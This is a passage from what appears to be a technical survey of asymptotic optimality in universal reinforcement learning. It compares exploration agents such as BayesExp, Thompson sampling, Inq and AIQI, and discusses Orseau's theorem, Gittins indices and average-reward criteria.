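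A more selective agent can measure how much an experience would teach it. The information gain from a further stretch of history $h'$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, between the posterior weights after and before it:

$$\mathrm{IG}(h'\mid h)=\sum_{\nu} w(\nu\mid hh')\,\ln\frac{w(\nu\mid hh')}{w(\nu\mid h)}.$$

If the untested door has a 0.1 chance of paying, the expected information gain from opening it is $0.1\ln 10+0.9\ln(1/0.9)$, or about 0.325. Opening it a second time has no information gain, and neither does tossing a coin that the agent knows is fair, although the agent cannot predict how the coin will land.

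A knowledge-seeking agent maximizes expected information gain and ignores reward. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) compares it with two variants. These three agents and the Bayes-optimal agent differ only in what they maximize. One variant, the Shannon version, maximizes the entropy of its predictions, so it values the thousandth toss of a fair coin as highly as the first.

Lattimore's 2013 doctoral thesis combined a knowledge-seeking agent with a Bayes-optimal one. The combination, BayesExp, uses thresholds $\varepsilon_t$ that decrease towards zero. Leike describes the procedure at step $t$ as follows:

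1. Calculate the highest expected information gain that any policy could achieve within the effective horizon, defined here as the number of steps that carry all but a fraction $\varepsilon_t$ of the remaining weight.
2. If this gain exceeds $\varepsilon_t$, follow the most informative policy for that entire horizon.
3. Otherwise, take one step of the Bayes-optimal policy.

For example, if $\varepsilon_t=t^{-1/4}$, the threshold falls below 0.325 at step 90, and BayesExp then opens the untested door if it has not already done so.

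BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal even in stochastic environments, provided that the effective horizon tends to zero as a fraction of the agent's age. The main reason is that the total information the agent expects to gain over its lifetime cannot exceed the entropy of its prior, $\sum_\nu w(\nu)\ln(1/w(\nu))$. Each exploration phase started by step $t$ has an expected information gain above $\varepsilon_t$, so if the entropy is 10, the agent expects to start at most $10/\varepsilon_t$ phases by then.

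With the same thresholds and $\gamma=0.9$, this allows about 316 phases of at most 33 steps by step 1,000,000, or about 1% of the agent's time. By step 100,000,000 the share is at most 0.044%. These are expectations under the mixture. In the true environment $\mu$ they can be larger by a factor of up to $1/w(\mu)$, which is constant and so does not affect the limit.

Between exploration phases, the agent expects little information from any policy, so any given policy must have nearly the same results in all the environments that still have substantial posterior weight. The true environment is one of them, because its posterior weight does not tend to zero. The Bayes-optimal policy is therefore nearly optimal in the true environment.

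BayesExp makes no random choices, so by the impossibility theorem for deterministic policies, it cannot be strongly optimal in all computable environments. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* (2014) analyzes a similar combination of a Bayes-optimal policy and an exploring policy over finite times. Lattimore and Hutter report that it attains minimax bounds on sample complexity, the number of steps at which an agent is far from optimal, and that it adapts when the environment is easier than the worst case.

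One drawback of information gain is that it counts facts that don't affect how much reward the agent can get. Suppose a third door pays either 0.1 or 0.3 at every step. BayesExp eventually opens it to find out which, although the door at 0.6 is better in either case. *Exploration Potential* (Leike, 2016) proposes a measure of exploration that takes rewards into account, and reports that the resulting criterion is necessary and sufficient for asymptotic optimality.

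### Thompson sampling

Thompson's rule for bandits also avoids this drawback. Leike and colleagues adapted it to general environments:

1. Draw an environment at random, using the posterior weights as probabilities.
2. Follow the optimal policy for that environment for one effective horizon, which again carries all but a fraction $\varepsilon_t$ of the remaining weight.
3. Update the weights and return to step 1.

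The agent never opens the door that gives a reward of 0.1 or 0.3, because opening it isn't optimal in any environment the agent could draw. It opens the door that might give a reward of 1 when it draws an environment in which that door does. If such environments have a total weight of 0.1, this takes ten draws on average.

Leike and colleagues proved that this policy is optimal in mean for any countable class of environments that contains the true one. The theorem holds however fast the effective horizon grows, and it covers environments that never return to an earlier state.

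The proof relies on the agent's predictions about its own policy becoming accurate. The posterior weights also converge, and a finite set of environments eventually holds nearly all of the weight. Let $w_{\min}$ be the smallest weight that any of these environments ever has. The agent may draw a new environment once within the next effective horizon, so it follows the optimal policy for any given environment in the set throughout that horizon with probability at least $w_{\min}^2$. The error in predicting any of these policies is therefore at most $1/w_{\min}^2$ times the error in predicting the agent's own policy. For example, if $w_{\min}=0.1$ and the error for the agent's own policy is 0.0001, the error for each of these optimal policies is at most 0.01.

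Now let $\rho$ be the environment drawn. With high probability, $\rho$ and the true environment $\mu$ assign nearly the same value to the optimal policy of each, say to within $b$. Therefore

$$V^*_\mu\;\le\;V^{\pi^*_\mu}_\rho+b\;\le\;V^*_\rho+b\;\le\;V^{\pi^*_\rho}_\mu+2b.$$

The middle step holds because no policy has a higher value in $\rho$ than the optimal one. The agent's current policy is therefore within $2b$ of optimal in the true environment. Over time, $b$ and the probability of an unlucky draw both tend to zero, so the expected gap does too.

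Like an agent that always completes its tests in the up/down problem, the agent isn't strongly optimal because it commits itself for a whole horizon. In Leike and colleagues' example, a path to a higher reward never opens in the true environment but opens at some later step in others. However often the agent has tested the path, it still gives positive weight to environments where the path has yet to open, so it keeps drawing them occasionally.

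Each time, it follows the path to the end, although turning back after the first action would be worth at least 0.045 more at $\gamma=0.9$. The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that an agent that draws a new environment at every step could be strongly optimal under strong assumptions about discounting.

The 2016 paper proves that Thompson sampling is optimal in mean, but leaves open whether it is weakly optimal. Optimality in mean does not imply weak optimality. Cohen and colleagues nevertheless describe Thompson sampling as weakly optimal and attribute the result to the 2016 paper, as does *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020).

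### Inq

An agent can avoid committing itself by exploring at random at each step, but it also has to explore often enough. The simplest such rule is $\varepsilon$-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with some small probability and otherwise takes the action that looks best. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* notes that simple rules like this are asymptotically optimal only in a much more restricted set of environments, and identifies environments that keep changing as a key difficulty.

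An agent that accurately predicts the results of its usual behavior may still be wrong about the results of behavior it almost never tries. If it makes some sequence of $m$ exploratory actions with probability $p^m$, its error in predicting the result could be as large as its overall prediction error divided by $p^m$. If the schedule for lowering $p$ doesn't depend on what the agent has learned, $p^m$ may fall faster than the overall prediction error.

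The strongly optimal agent of Cohen and colleagues, called Inq for "Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner", ties its probability of exploring to what it expects to learn. An expedition of length $m$ is the plan for $m$ steps with the highest expected information gain at the time it begins. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. For every length $m$, consider the expedition that would begin now and those that would have begun 1, 2, and up to $m-1$ steps ago.
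2. Take the next action of each such expedition with probability $\rho=\min\{1/(m^2(m+1)),\;\eta G\}$, where $G$ is the information gain expected at its start and $\eta$ is a constant.
3. With the remaining probability, take the Bayes-optimal action.

The first term in the minimum keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1 and makes long expeditions rarer. It caps the probability at 1/2 for the one-step expedition, 1/12 for each of the two possible two-step expeditions, and 1/36 for each of the three possible three-step expeditions. Together, all expeditions of 100 steps or more have a probability of at most 1%.

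Inq is strongly optimal in every computable environment if it has a bounded horizon and a prior with finite entropy. To keep the entropy finite, Inq's prior penalizes complexity slightly more than AIXI's does, weighting each environment $\nu$ in proportion to $2^{-(1+\varepsilon)K(\nu)}$ for some positive $\varepsilon$.

Finite entropy makes exploration fade, because the agent cannot keep expecting to learn a substantial amount. An $m$-step expedition has the same $\rho$ at each of its steps, so the agent completes it with probability at least $\rho^m$. Its expected information gain is at least $\rho/\eta$, so each starting time contributes at least $\rho^{m+1}/\eta$ to the information the agent expects to gain. Since the total cannot exceed the prior's entropy, written $\mathrm{Ent}(w)$, summing over the possible starting times gives

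$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\sum_t \rho_t^{\,m+1}\Big]\;\le\;\frac{m\,\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w(\mu)},$$

where $\rho_t$ is the probability for the expedition that begins at step $t$. A sum with a finite expectation must have terms that tend to zero, so the agent becomes less and less likely to join expeditions of any given length. Very long expeditions are always rare, so the total probability of exploring also tends to zero.

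When every expedition of length $m$ is expected to yield almost no information, the mixture must predict the results of every $m$-step plan almost correctly. With a bounded horizon, there is a fixed $m$ for which the next $m$ steps carry nearly all of the discount weight at every age. The Bayes-optimal policy is then nearly optimal in the true environment, and Inq follows it for the next $m$ steps with probability close to 1.

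The bound is far too weak to predict when exploration will fade. With $\eta=1$, an entropy of 10 and a weight of 0.01 on the true environment, the probability of joining a three-step expedition could exceed 0.02 at as many as about 19 billion steps without violating the bound.

Cohen and colleagues also compared approximate versions of Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling in simulated grids of 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 cells. One cell in each grid contained a dispenser that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 whenever the agent entered it. They averaged the results over 50 simulations, with $\gamma=0.99$ and $\eta=1$, and each agent planned 6 steps ahead using 600 sampled futures per decision. All three performed comparably on the small grid. On the large grid, Inq performed about as well as BayesExp and better than Thompson sampling.

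The paper's explanation is that a Thompson-sampling agent often draws an environment whose dispenser lies beyond its planning horizon. It then expects no benefit from any direction and moves at random, while the other two agents still gain information by visiting new cells. This disadvantage depends partly on the short planning horizon, which covers only about 6% of the discount weight at $\gamma=0.99$, while opposite corners of the large grid are 38 moves apart. The experiment therefore supports information-seeking as a practical method for agents with short planning horizons, but it does not test the difference between strong and weak optimality.

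### AIQI: predicting returns without a model of the world

BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq all learn a model of the environment and use it to plan. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, describe an agent that does neither. It is called AIQI, for "Universal AI with Q-Induction", and it learns to predict its own return, the discounted sum of its rewards over the next $H$ steps. Each of its hypotheses is a return-predictor, a rule that gives a probability for every possible return after every history and action. The agent works as follows:

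1. For each available action, use a Bayesian mixture of return-predictors to calculate the expected return.
2. With probability $1-\tau$, take the action with the highest expected return. With probability $\tau$, take a random action.
3. Once the rewards of the next $H$ steps are known, use the actual return to update the weights of the return-predictors.

Because of the delay in step 3, the agent has to make new predictions before it knows how its most recent ones turned out. AIQI therefore uses $N$ separate mixtures in rotation, with $N$ at least $H$, so that the return a mixture last predicted is complete by the time that mixture is used again. AIQI also rounds each return down to one of a fixed number of levels, so that there are finitely many values to predict.

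Kim and Lee prove that, for any tolerance above zero, AIQI with suitable settings is strongly asymptotically optimal up to that tolerance, meaning that with probability 1 its gap eventually stays below any level above the tolerance. No deterministic policy can achieve this in all computable environments for a tolerance below 1/4. For a tolerance of 0.1 at $\gamma=0.9$, it is enough to set $\tau=0.001$, use 1,000 levels of return, predict returns over $H=66$ steps and rotate among $N=104$ mixtures.

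The proof first shows that AIQI's predictions of its own returns become accurate. The agent never stops taking random actions, so every short sequence of actions keeps a fixed positive probability, and the predictions must also become accurate for short detours from its usual behavior. A falling probability of exploration would not guarantee this.

The second part of the proof shows why accurate predictions are enough, even though they assume that the agent goes on acting as it does now. Let $\delta_1$ be the amount the agent could gain by choosing its best action now and then following its usual policy. The gap between the optimal value and the agent's own value satisfies

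$$g(h)\;\le\;\delta_1(h)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[g(h')\big],$$

where $h'$ is the history one step later, after the action for which the optimal policy's advantage over the agent's own is greatest. Applying this repeatedly for $L$ steps bounds the gap by $\gamma^L$ plus a discounted sum of one-step gains. With the settings above, random exploration, rounding and the cut-off after 66 steps contribute at most 0.006 to each one-step gain. This adds up to at most 0.06, and $\gamma^L$ is less than 0.02 for $L=39$. About 0.02 is left for errors in the learned predictions.

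The proof gives no useful estimate of how long this takes. If the agent has two actions, its random exploration guarantees each action a probability of only 0.0005, and the proof must cover detours of 39 steps. Its argument therefore applies only once the prediction error is below $10^{-120}$. A designer who wants a smaller tolerance must choose it in advance, because the agent never stops exploring at the rate $\tau$.

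The theorem's main assumption is that AIQI's hypotheses have a grain of truth, meaning that they include the true probabilities of the agent's returns under its own policy. But that policy depends on the agent's predictions, which depend on the hypotheses.

One solution uses a reflective oracle, an idealized device that answers questions about programs that can consult it, sometimes at random to avoid contradictions. The true return-predictor belongs to the class if the class contains every return-predictor that a program with this oracle can approximate, and if such a program can also approximate the environment. The assumption is therefore consistent, but this solution does not provide a program that an ordinary computer could run.

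Learning returns instead of an environment has a further disadvantage when the data come from another policy. Hutter's self-optimizing theorem covers such data for Bayes-optimal agents, but Kim and Lee prove that AIQI has no comparable guarantee. A simple version of their counterexample has two-step episodes. Choosing action 1 twice earns a reward of 1, choosing it only in the first step earns 0, and starting with any other action earns 0.3. The policy that generates the data often starts with action 1 but then repeats it only 15% of the time.

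In these data, starting with action 1 earns 0.15 on average, and starting with another action earns 0.3. AIQI learns these averages and avoids action 1, although it could earn 1 by choosing that action twice. An agent with a model of the environment can work out the result of a policy that nobody has followed. The class in the counterexample contains only this environment, so a Bayes-optimal agent would know from the start to always choose action 1.

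Kim and Lee tested a computable approximation of AIQI on biased rock-paper-scissors, a simplified form of poker and a 4-by-4 grid. They compared it with an approximation of AIXI that also predicts using context-tree weighting, but searches through possible futures before each action. Over 8 runs of each experiment, AIQI earned more reward for the same computing time because it doesn't need this search.

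This is evidence that AIQI needs less computation, but it does not show that AIQI learns more from each observation, because AIQI ran for 100,000 steps and the AIXI approximation ran for 10,000. Earlier work had found that the AIXI approximation can reach optimal performance with far more computation. The experiments also set $N=H$, while the theorem requires a larger $N$, so the theorem's guarantee does not cover the tested version of AIQI.

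### Repairing the proof for Self-AIXI

AIQI is a modification of Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023. Self-AIXI learns two mixtures, one of possible environments and one of policies it might be following. At each step it predicts how well it would do if it took each action and then followed its own policy, and it takes the action with the highest predicted value. This replaces AIXI's search for the best plan with a prediction of the agent's own behavior.

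The original proof that Self-AIXI is asymptotically optimal needed special assumptions, including one about behavior that departs from the agent's own policy. Kim and Lee, following a criticism by Cole Wyeth, regard these assumptions as unjustified. They repair the proof by changing the agent to take a random action with probability $\tau$, as AIQI does. Accurate predictions about the agent's own behavior then extend to short departures from its policy, and the rest of the proof is almost the same as AIQI's.

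The proof still assumes that the true environment and the agent's own policy have positive weight in their respective mixtures. The modified agent is strongly optimal only up to a tolerance that depends on $\tau$, and the proof does not show that the original Self-AIXI is exactly optimal.

The table lists each agent's guarantees. Each guarantee requires the agent's hypotheses to include the true environment, or for AIQI the true return-predictor. No program can carry out any of these policies for the class of all computable environments and keep its guarantee, unless the tolerance is large.

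| Agent | Guarantee | Main assumptions | Computability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic, deterministic environments | Exactly optimal from some step onwards | Finite class, geometric discounting | A program can approximate it if the environments are computable |
| Optimistic, random environments | Gap tends to zero, except with a small probability chosen in advance | Finite class, geometric discounting | A program can approximate it if the environments are computable |
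| BayesExp | Weak | Finite-entropy prior, horizon a vanishing fraction of the agent's age | Only for smaller classes |
| Thompson sampling | In mean | Countable class, any discounting | Only for smaller classes |
| Inq | Strong | Finite-entropy prior, bounded horizon | Only for smaller classes, such as finite ones |
| AIQI | Strong, up to a chosen tolerance | Grain of truth about its own returns, geometric or faster discounting | The general solution needs a reflective oracle; a computable approximation exists |
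| Self-AIXI with random exploration | Strong, up to a tolerance that depends on $\tau$ | Positive weight on the true environment and on its own policy, geometric discounting | Not for all computable environments |

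## Why the two main criteria select different agents: when to stop exploring

A Bayes-optimal agent explores only when it expects to gain from it, so it may stop while still unsure whether something better exists. An agent that stops too early is not optimal in the long run. This conflict arises even in a problem with two doors, which is small enough that we can calculate what each kind of agent gives up.

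### A single trial

Consider again the agent that knows one door gives a reward of 0.6 at every step and has never tried a second door. With probability $q$, the second door gives a reward of 1 at every step; otherwise it always gives 0. At $\gamma = 0.9$, trying the second door once and then keeping to the better one is worth $0.54+0.46q$, which exceeds 0.6 only if $q$ is above about 0.13. Let $q = 0.05$. Trying the second door is then worth 0.563, so the Bayes-optimal agent never tries it.

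A long-run optimal agent cannot behave this way. If the untried door is the better one, an agent that never opens it has a gap of 0.4 at every step, so neither the gap nor its average tends to zero. Strong and weak asymptotic optimality therefore both require the agent to eventually open the door with probability 1.

More patience makes the Bayes-optimal agent more willing to try. If the known door pays $s$, the threshold is

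$$q^*=\frac{s(1-\gamma)}{1-\gamma s}.$$

With $s = 0.6$, the threshold is about 0.015 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 0.0015 at $\gamma = 0.999$. An agent with $q = 0.05$ tries the door if $\gamma$ is above about 0.965. But the threshold is positive for every $\gamma$ below 1, so under geometric discounting there is always some probability of success too small to justify a trial.

### Postponing the trial

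Long-run optimality requires a trial but sets no deadline for it. Suppose an agent opens the known door for $n$ steps and then tries the other one. At the moment of the trial, its value in the mixture is $0.6-0.563=0.037$ below the Bayes-optimal value. From the first step, the same loss counts for only $0.9^n$ as much:

| When the agent tries the door | Value in the mixture at the first step | Value if the door pays 1 | Value if the door pays 0 | Optimal in the long run? |
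|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 0.5630 | 1.000 | 0.5400 | Yes |
| After 10 steps | 0.5871 | 0.739 | 0.5791 | Yes |
| After 50 steps | 0.5998 | 0.602 | 0.5997 | Yes |
| Never | 0.6000 | 0.600 | 0.6000 | No |

Postponing the trial by 50 steps reduces the loss from it to about 0.0002, measured from the start. But when the trial is due, the loss is still 0.037, and an agent that recalculated its plan would cancel the trial. A long-run optimal agent therefore cannot be exactly Bayes-optimal after every history, although it can come as close as we like at the first step.

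The same trick works in much larger classes. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* shows that if two policies act identically for the first $k$ steps, their initial values in any environment differ by at most the fraction of discount weight that falls after step $k$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, this fraction is below 0.0001 after 88 steps. An agent could therefore act Bayes-optimally for 88 steps and then switch to a fresh copy of Inq, and its initial value would be less than 0.0001 below the Bayes-optimal value. Inq's guarantee would still hold, because what remains of a computable environment after 88 steps is also a computable environment.

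No delay is the best compromise, though, because delaying the trial longer always raises the agent's value in the mixture, but an agent that delays it forever is no longer optimal in the long run. Delay also reduces the trial's possible benefit along with its possible loss. If the door is rewarding, trying it at once is worth 1, while trying it after 50 steps is worth only 0.602, barely more than never trying it.

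By choosing at random, an agent can keep its expected loss small at every step, including the step at which it tries the door. If it tries the door with probability 0.001 at each step until it has done so, it waits 1,000 steps on average and eventually tries the door with probability 1. Before each random choice, the expected loss from all future trials is less than 0.0004. In this problem, then, an agent that is optimal in the long run cannot be exactly Bayes-optimal, but it can be nearly Bayes-optimal at every step.

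### Incomplete learning in bandits

Even an agent with a hopeful prior can abandon the best option after a little bad luck, so the problem isn't limited to agents that begin by thinking the untried door is probably worthless.

In 1974 the economist Michael Rothschild studied a shop that can charge either of two prices and does not know how likely customers are to buy at each. The shop can learn about a price only by charging it. He showed that a shop that maximizes its expected discounted profit eventually settles on one price, which may be the less profitable one. Two shops with identical customers and initial beliefs can therefore end up charging different prices forever.

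The Gittins index, which applies to bandits with independent arms and geometric discounting, makes the reason clear. An arm's index is the reward $\lambda$ that would make the agent indifferent between receiving $\lambda$ at every step forever and pulling the arm now with the right to switch to $\lambda$ at any later time. John Gittins proved in the 1970s that always pulling the arm with the highest index is Bayes-optimal.

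The index of the untried door satisfies $\lambda = q+0.9\lambda(1-q)$, which gives

$$\lambda=\frac{q}{1-0.9(1-q)}=\frac{0.05}{0.145}\approx 0.345.$$

The unknown door's expected reward is only 0.05, so most of its index comes from what the agent could learn by opening it. The known door's index is 0.6, and the agent keeps opening that door.

The agent might instead choose between the known door and an arm that pays 1 with an unknown probability and 0 otherwise. If the agent initially considers every probability equally likely, the arm's index is about 0.70, so the agent pulls it. If the first pull pays nothing, the index drops to about 0.50 and the agent goes back to the known door. The index then stays at 0.50 because the agent collects no more data about the arm. If the arm in fact pays 90% of the time, the first pull has a one-in-ten chance of paying nothing, after which the agent loses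 an average of 0.3 per step forever. A more patient agent would allow the arm more failures, but would also give up after a long enough run of them.

The same reasoning explains why an agent with several unknown arms settles on one of them. If it pulled two arms infinitely often, it would learn their average rewards, and their indices would converge to those averages. Unless the averages were equal, the agent would then stop pulling the worse arm. So it ends up pulling a single arm, and the indices of the others stay where they were after their last pulls. With positive probability, early bad luck leaves the best arm's index too low for the agent to pull it again. In 2000 Brezzi and Lai proved that incomplete learning occurs in discounted bandits under much more general conditions.

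### Orseau's theorem

AIXI's broader prior, which includes every computable environment, does not ensure that it explores enough. Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions a conjecture that it was strongly asymptotically optimal. But Orseau (2010), in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, proved that AIXI can be suboptimal. He extended the result to agents with infinite horizons and any static prior, meaning one that the agent fixes at the start and changes only by Bayes' rule. According to Lattimore and Hutter, the result implies that no Bayesian agent of this kind is even weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable stochastic environments. Orseau (2013) returned to the subject in *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions*.

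According to Lattimore and Hutter, the key idea of the 2010 proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring. A smaller class of environments shows why this leads to failure under any prior that gives positive weight to every environment in the class. As before, the known door gives a reward of 0.6. In environment $\mu$, the other door never gives a reward. In environment $\nu_k$, it gives no reward before step $k$ and a reward of 1 from step $k$ onwards. The class consists of $\mu$ and one $\nu_k$ for each $k$.

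Suppose the agent opens the second door at step $t$ and gets nothing. This rules out every $\nu_k$ with $k\le t$. Let $P$ be the total posterior weight of the environments in which the door starts to pay later. Any plan that begins by opening the door again is worth at most 1 in those environments and at most 0.54 in $\mu$, so its value in the mixture is at most $0.54+0.46P$. Once $P$ is below 0.13, never opening the door again is better.

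If the agent is in $\mu$ and keeps testing the door, $P$ must eventually fall below 0.13. The weights of all the $\nu_k$ have a finite sum, so the part of the sum beyond step $t$ shrinks to zero as $t$ grows. For example, let $\mu$ have weight 1/2 and $\nu_k$ have weight $2^{-(k+1)}$. After a failed trial at step $t$, $P$ is $1/(2^t+1)$. A failure at step 3 lowers it to 1/9, or about 0.11, and the agent never opens the door again.

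Let $T$ be the step of the agent's last trial in $\mu$, or 0 if it makes none. In $\nu_{T+1}$, the second door starts giving reward only at step $T+1$, so the agent sees what it would see in $\mu$ and behaves the same way. It never discovers the change. Its gap is 0.4 at every later step, so it isn't weakly optimal either.

Spreading the prior more thinly over the possible opening times only delays the last trial, so every prior leads to failure in some environment. This result is stronger than the one about dogmatic priors, which shows that specially designed priors prevent exploration. But this calculation alone is not a proof for AIXI, because the class of all computable environments also includes ones where the known door stops giving reward.

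Lattimore and Hutter found the theorem somewhat surprising, because people normally assume that Bayesian agents balance exploration and exploitation in a principled way. It reminded them of earlier results by Diaconis and Freedman, who showed that a Bayesian who only observes can also fail to converge on the truth, though the details are very different. In the example with the second door, the agent correctly predicts its own rewards but fails because it stops collecting data about the alternative.

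### When the criteria agree

A growing horizon removes the conflict in the original problem. Suppose the discount weights are $1/(k(k+1))$, so that the next step carries only $1/(t+1)$ of the weight remaining at step $t$. A failed trial then matters less and less as the agent ages, while a successful one still raises every future reward by 0.4. The threshold for a trial to beat never trying becomes

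$$q^*_t=\frac{0.6}{1+0.4t},$$

which tends to zero. With $q = 0.05$, trying the door beats never trying it from step 28 onwards. Waiting a little longer reduces the cost of failure further, and the best time for the trial is step 55 or 56, which are equally good. For any positive $q$ there is some step at which the Bayes-optimal agent makes the trial.

The same discounting also helps when the door may start to give the higher reward at an unknown time, though the agent learns extremely slowly. With the weights used above, if a trial at step 3 fails, the agent tries again at about step 22. If that trial fails too, it waits until about step 12.6 million. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in this class, but if the door starts to give the higher reward at step 23, the agent misses it for more than 12 million steps.

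Hutter's self-optimizing theorem guarantees the same agreement for all ergodic Markov decision processes if the effective horizon grows without limit, but not for the class of all computable environments.

A more recent result relates the criteria without any assumption about the horizon. Kim and Lee proved that a policy that is strongly asymptotically optimal in every environment of a class, exactly or up to a tolerance $\varepsilon$, is also optimal in the mixture in the limit, up to the same tolerance. Their proof begins with the inequality

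$$V^*_\xi(h)-V^\pi_\xi(h)\;\le\;\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid h)\big(V^*_\nu(h)-V^\pi_\nu(h)\big).$$

The left side is the policy's shortfall from Bayes optimality after history $h$, and the right side is its average gap under the posterior weights. The inequality holds because the best single policy for the mixture cannot do better, on average, than using the optimal policy for each environment.

The posterior weights converge as the history grows. With probability 1, the policy's gap on the agent's actual history falls to $\varepsilon$ or less in every environment that keeps positive weight in the limit. Some finite set of these environments holds, say, 99% of the limiting weight. The gap in each environment in this set eventually stays below $\varepsilon+0.01$, and the remaining environments eventually have a combined weight of at most 0.02. The average gap is then at most $\varepsilon+0.03$. Repeating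 the argument with smaller numbers brings this bound as close to $\varepsilon$ as we like.

In the two-door problem, an agent that has tried the door knows which environment it is in, and from then on the same action is optimal under both criteria. A strongly optimal agent can therefore end up acting as a Bayes-optimal agent would with the same evidence, even though the Bayes-optimal agent would never have collected that evidence.

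Weak optimality would not be enough for this result. Suppose an agent tests the door with the unknown opening time at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, until the door gives a reward. This agent is weakly optimal, but if the reward never comes, it loses almost 0.06 of its value in the mixture at each late test. Its shortfall from Bayes optimality therefore does not converge to zero.

### Why the converse fails

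An agent can be exactly Bayes-optimal and still have a large gap in the true environment. In the two-door problem with $q=0.05$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the Bayes-optimal value is 0.6. An agent that knew which environment it was in would have value 1 with probability 0.05 and 0.6 otherwise, or 0.62 on average. The difference is the value of perfect information,

$$I(h)=\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid h)\,V^*_\nu(h)-V^*_\xi(h).$$

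Here $I(h)$ is 0.02, all of it from a gap of 0.4 in the environment with weight 0.05. The agent would give up at most 0.02 in value to learn whether the door is good. It can only find out by opening the door, which loses 0.06 if the door is bad, so it never opens it and $I(h)$ stays at 0.02 forever.

A Bayes-optimal policy is strongly asymptotically optimal throughout a class if and only if, in every environment of the class, the value of perfect information $I(h)$ tends to zero with probability 1 along the policy's own histories. For a Bayes-optimal policy, $I(h)$ equals the average gap on the right side of Kim and Lee's inequality. If this average tends to zero, so does the gap in the true environment, because that environment's posterior weight does not vanish. Conversely, if the policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in every environment of the class, the argument behind Kim and Lee's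 lemma shows that the average gap tends to zero.

On-policy convergence is not enough to meet this condition, because it covers only the policy that the agent follows.

### A failure to learn or a sensible refusal?

Leike and Hutter treat the lack of exploration as a fundamental problem. They argue that a discounting Bayesian agent has too little time to explore because it must start exploiting what it knows as soon as possible. It begins with little knowledge and relies heavily on its prior, and it explores too little to correct the prior's biases. Leike and Hutter suggest adding a separate exploration component, as BayesExp does.

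Others describe the same behavior more favorably. Aslanides interprets Orseau's theorem as meaning that the agent eventually finds its current policy good enough and decides that the expected payoff doesn't justify exploring further. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI differs from agents that receive a bonus for novelty in that it explores only when it expects this to be useful, and naturally stops once it is sufficiently certain about its environment. But "sufficiently certain" can be a low standard. The agent in the two-door problem stops exploring with a 5% chance that it is missing a much better door. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* considers it reasonable for AIXI to stop when exploration is not worth the risk, given how dangerous exploration can be.

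Refusing to explore can be sensible even when nothing is dangerous. Suppose the known door gives a reward of 0.95 and there are 100 other doors, exactly one of which gives 1 while the rest give nothing. A long-run optimal agent has to find the door that gives 1. If it tries the doors one at a time, it opens about 50 worthless ones on average and loses about 47 units of reward. The better door gives only 0.05 more per step than the known one, so the agent needs about 940 steps to recover the loss. At $\gamma = 0.9$, 99% of the weight falls on the next 44 steps, so the Bayes-optimal agent's refusal to search seems reasonable.

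The argument for refusing to explore depends on how accurate the agent's probabilities are. Imagine 100 agents that each face a separate copy of the original problem with $q = 0.05$. If the untried door is better in 5 of the copies, the agents are right to stay with the known door, since trying the other one immediately would lower their average value from 0.6 to 0.563. If it is better in 20 of them, trying it would raise the average to 0.632. A shop that has tested prices in many similar towns might have good reason to trust its 5% estimate. It is harder to justify trusting a figure that AIXI derives from an arbitrary choice of universal machine.

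A Bayesian can answer that such doubts belong in the prior. If the designer thinks the true frequency is equally likely to be 5% or 35%, then $q$ should be 0.2, and the agent will try the door. This works for a single door that either always gives a reward or never does. It does not help when the door may start giving one at any time, because under geometric discounting every prior then leads the agent to stop testing.

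The discount factor also needs justification. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the next ten steps carry about 65% of the weight. If the designer cares about the agent's rewards over thousands of steps, $\gamma$ should be much closer to 1, and the Bayes-optimal agent would then try the door even at $q = 0.05$.

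## Counting every reward: discounted value, average reward and regret

An agent's best action can depend on the discount factor even when the agent knows its environment perfectly, as in the earlier choice between a steady reward of 0.5 and a delayed reward of 1. Some criteria remove this dependence by weighting late rewards as much as early ones. These criteria often agree with discounting in small environments when $\gamma$ is high enough, but they can favor a different agent when a choice cannot be undone.

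### A choice that depends on the discount factor

Suppose an agent must choose once between two streams of reward, and knows both. The quick option pays 0.9 now and 0.3 at every later step. The slow option pays nothing now and 0.36 at every later step. Under geometric discounting, the first step has weight $1-\gamma$ and all later steps together have weight $\gamma$, so the values are

$$V_{\text{quick}}=0.9(1-\gamma)+0.3\gamma=0.9-0.6\gamma,\qquad V_{\text{slow}}=0.36\gamma .$$

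The slow option is better only if $0.96\gamma>0.9$, or $\gamma>0.9375$. At $\gamma=0.9$, the quick option is worth 0.36 and the slow option 0.324. At $\gamma=0.99$, the slow option is better, at about 0.356 compared with 0.306.

Without discounting, the slow option starts 0.9 behind and gains 0.06 per step, so the totals are equal after 16 steps. From then on, the slow option's lead grows without limit. An agent with $\gamma=0.9$ gives up that lead to get an early reward of 0.9.

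This is reasonable if the discount factor describes something real, such as a 10% chance at each step that the rewards will stop, but often it does not. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) point out in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* that some applications use discounting only to make a learning algorithm converge or to reduce the noise in its estimates. In those applications, the agent's preference for the quick option is a side effect of a technical setting.

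### Average reward, bias and Blackwell optimality

One alternative is to judge a policy by its average reward per step in the long run:

$$g^\pi=\lim_{m\to\infty}\frac1m\,\mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^m r_t\Big].$$

A policy is average-optimal if no other policy has a higher average from any starting state. The slow option has average 0.36 and the quick option 0.3, so an average-optimal agent chooses the slow one. The rewards from any finite number of steps don't affect the average. A policy that earns nothing for a million steps and 0.36 per step afterwards also has average 0.36.

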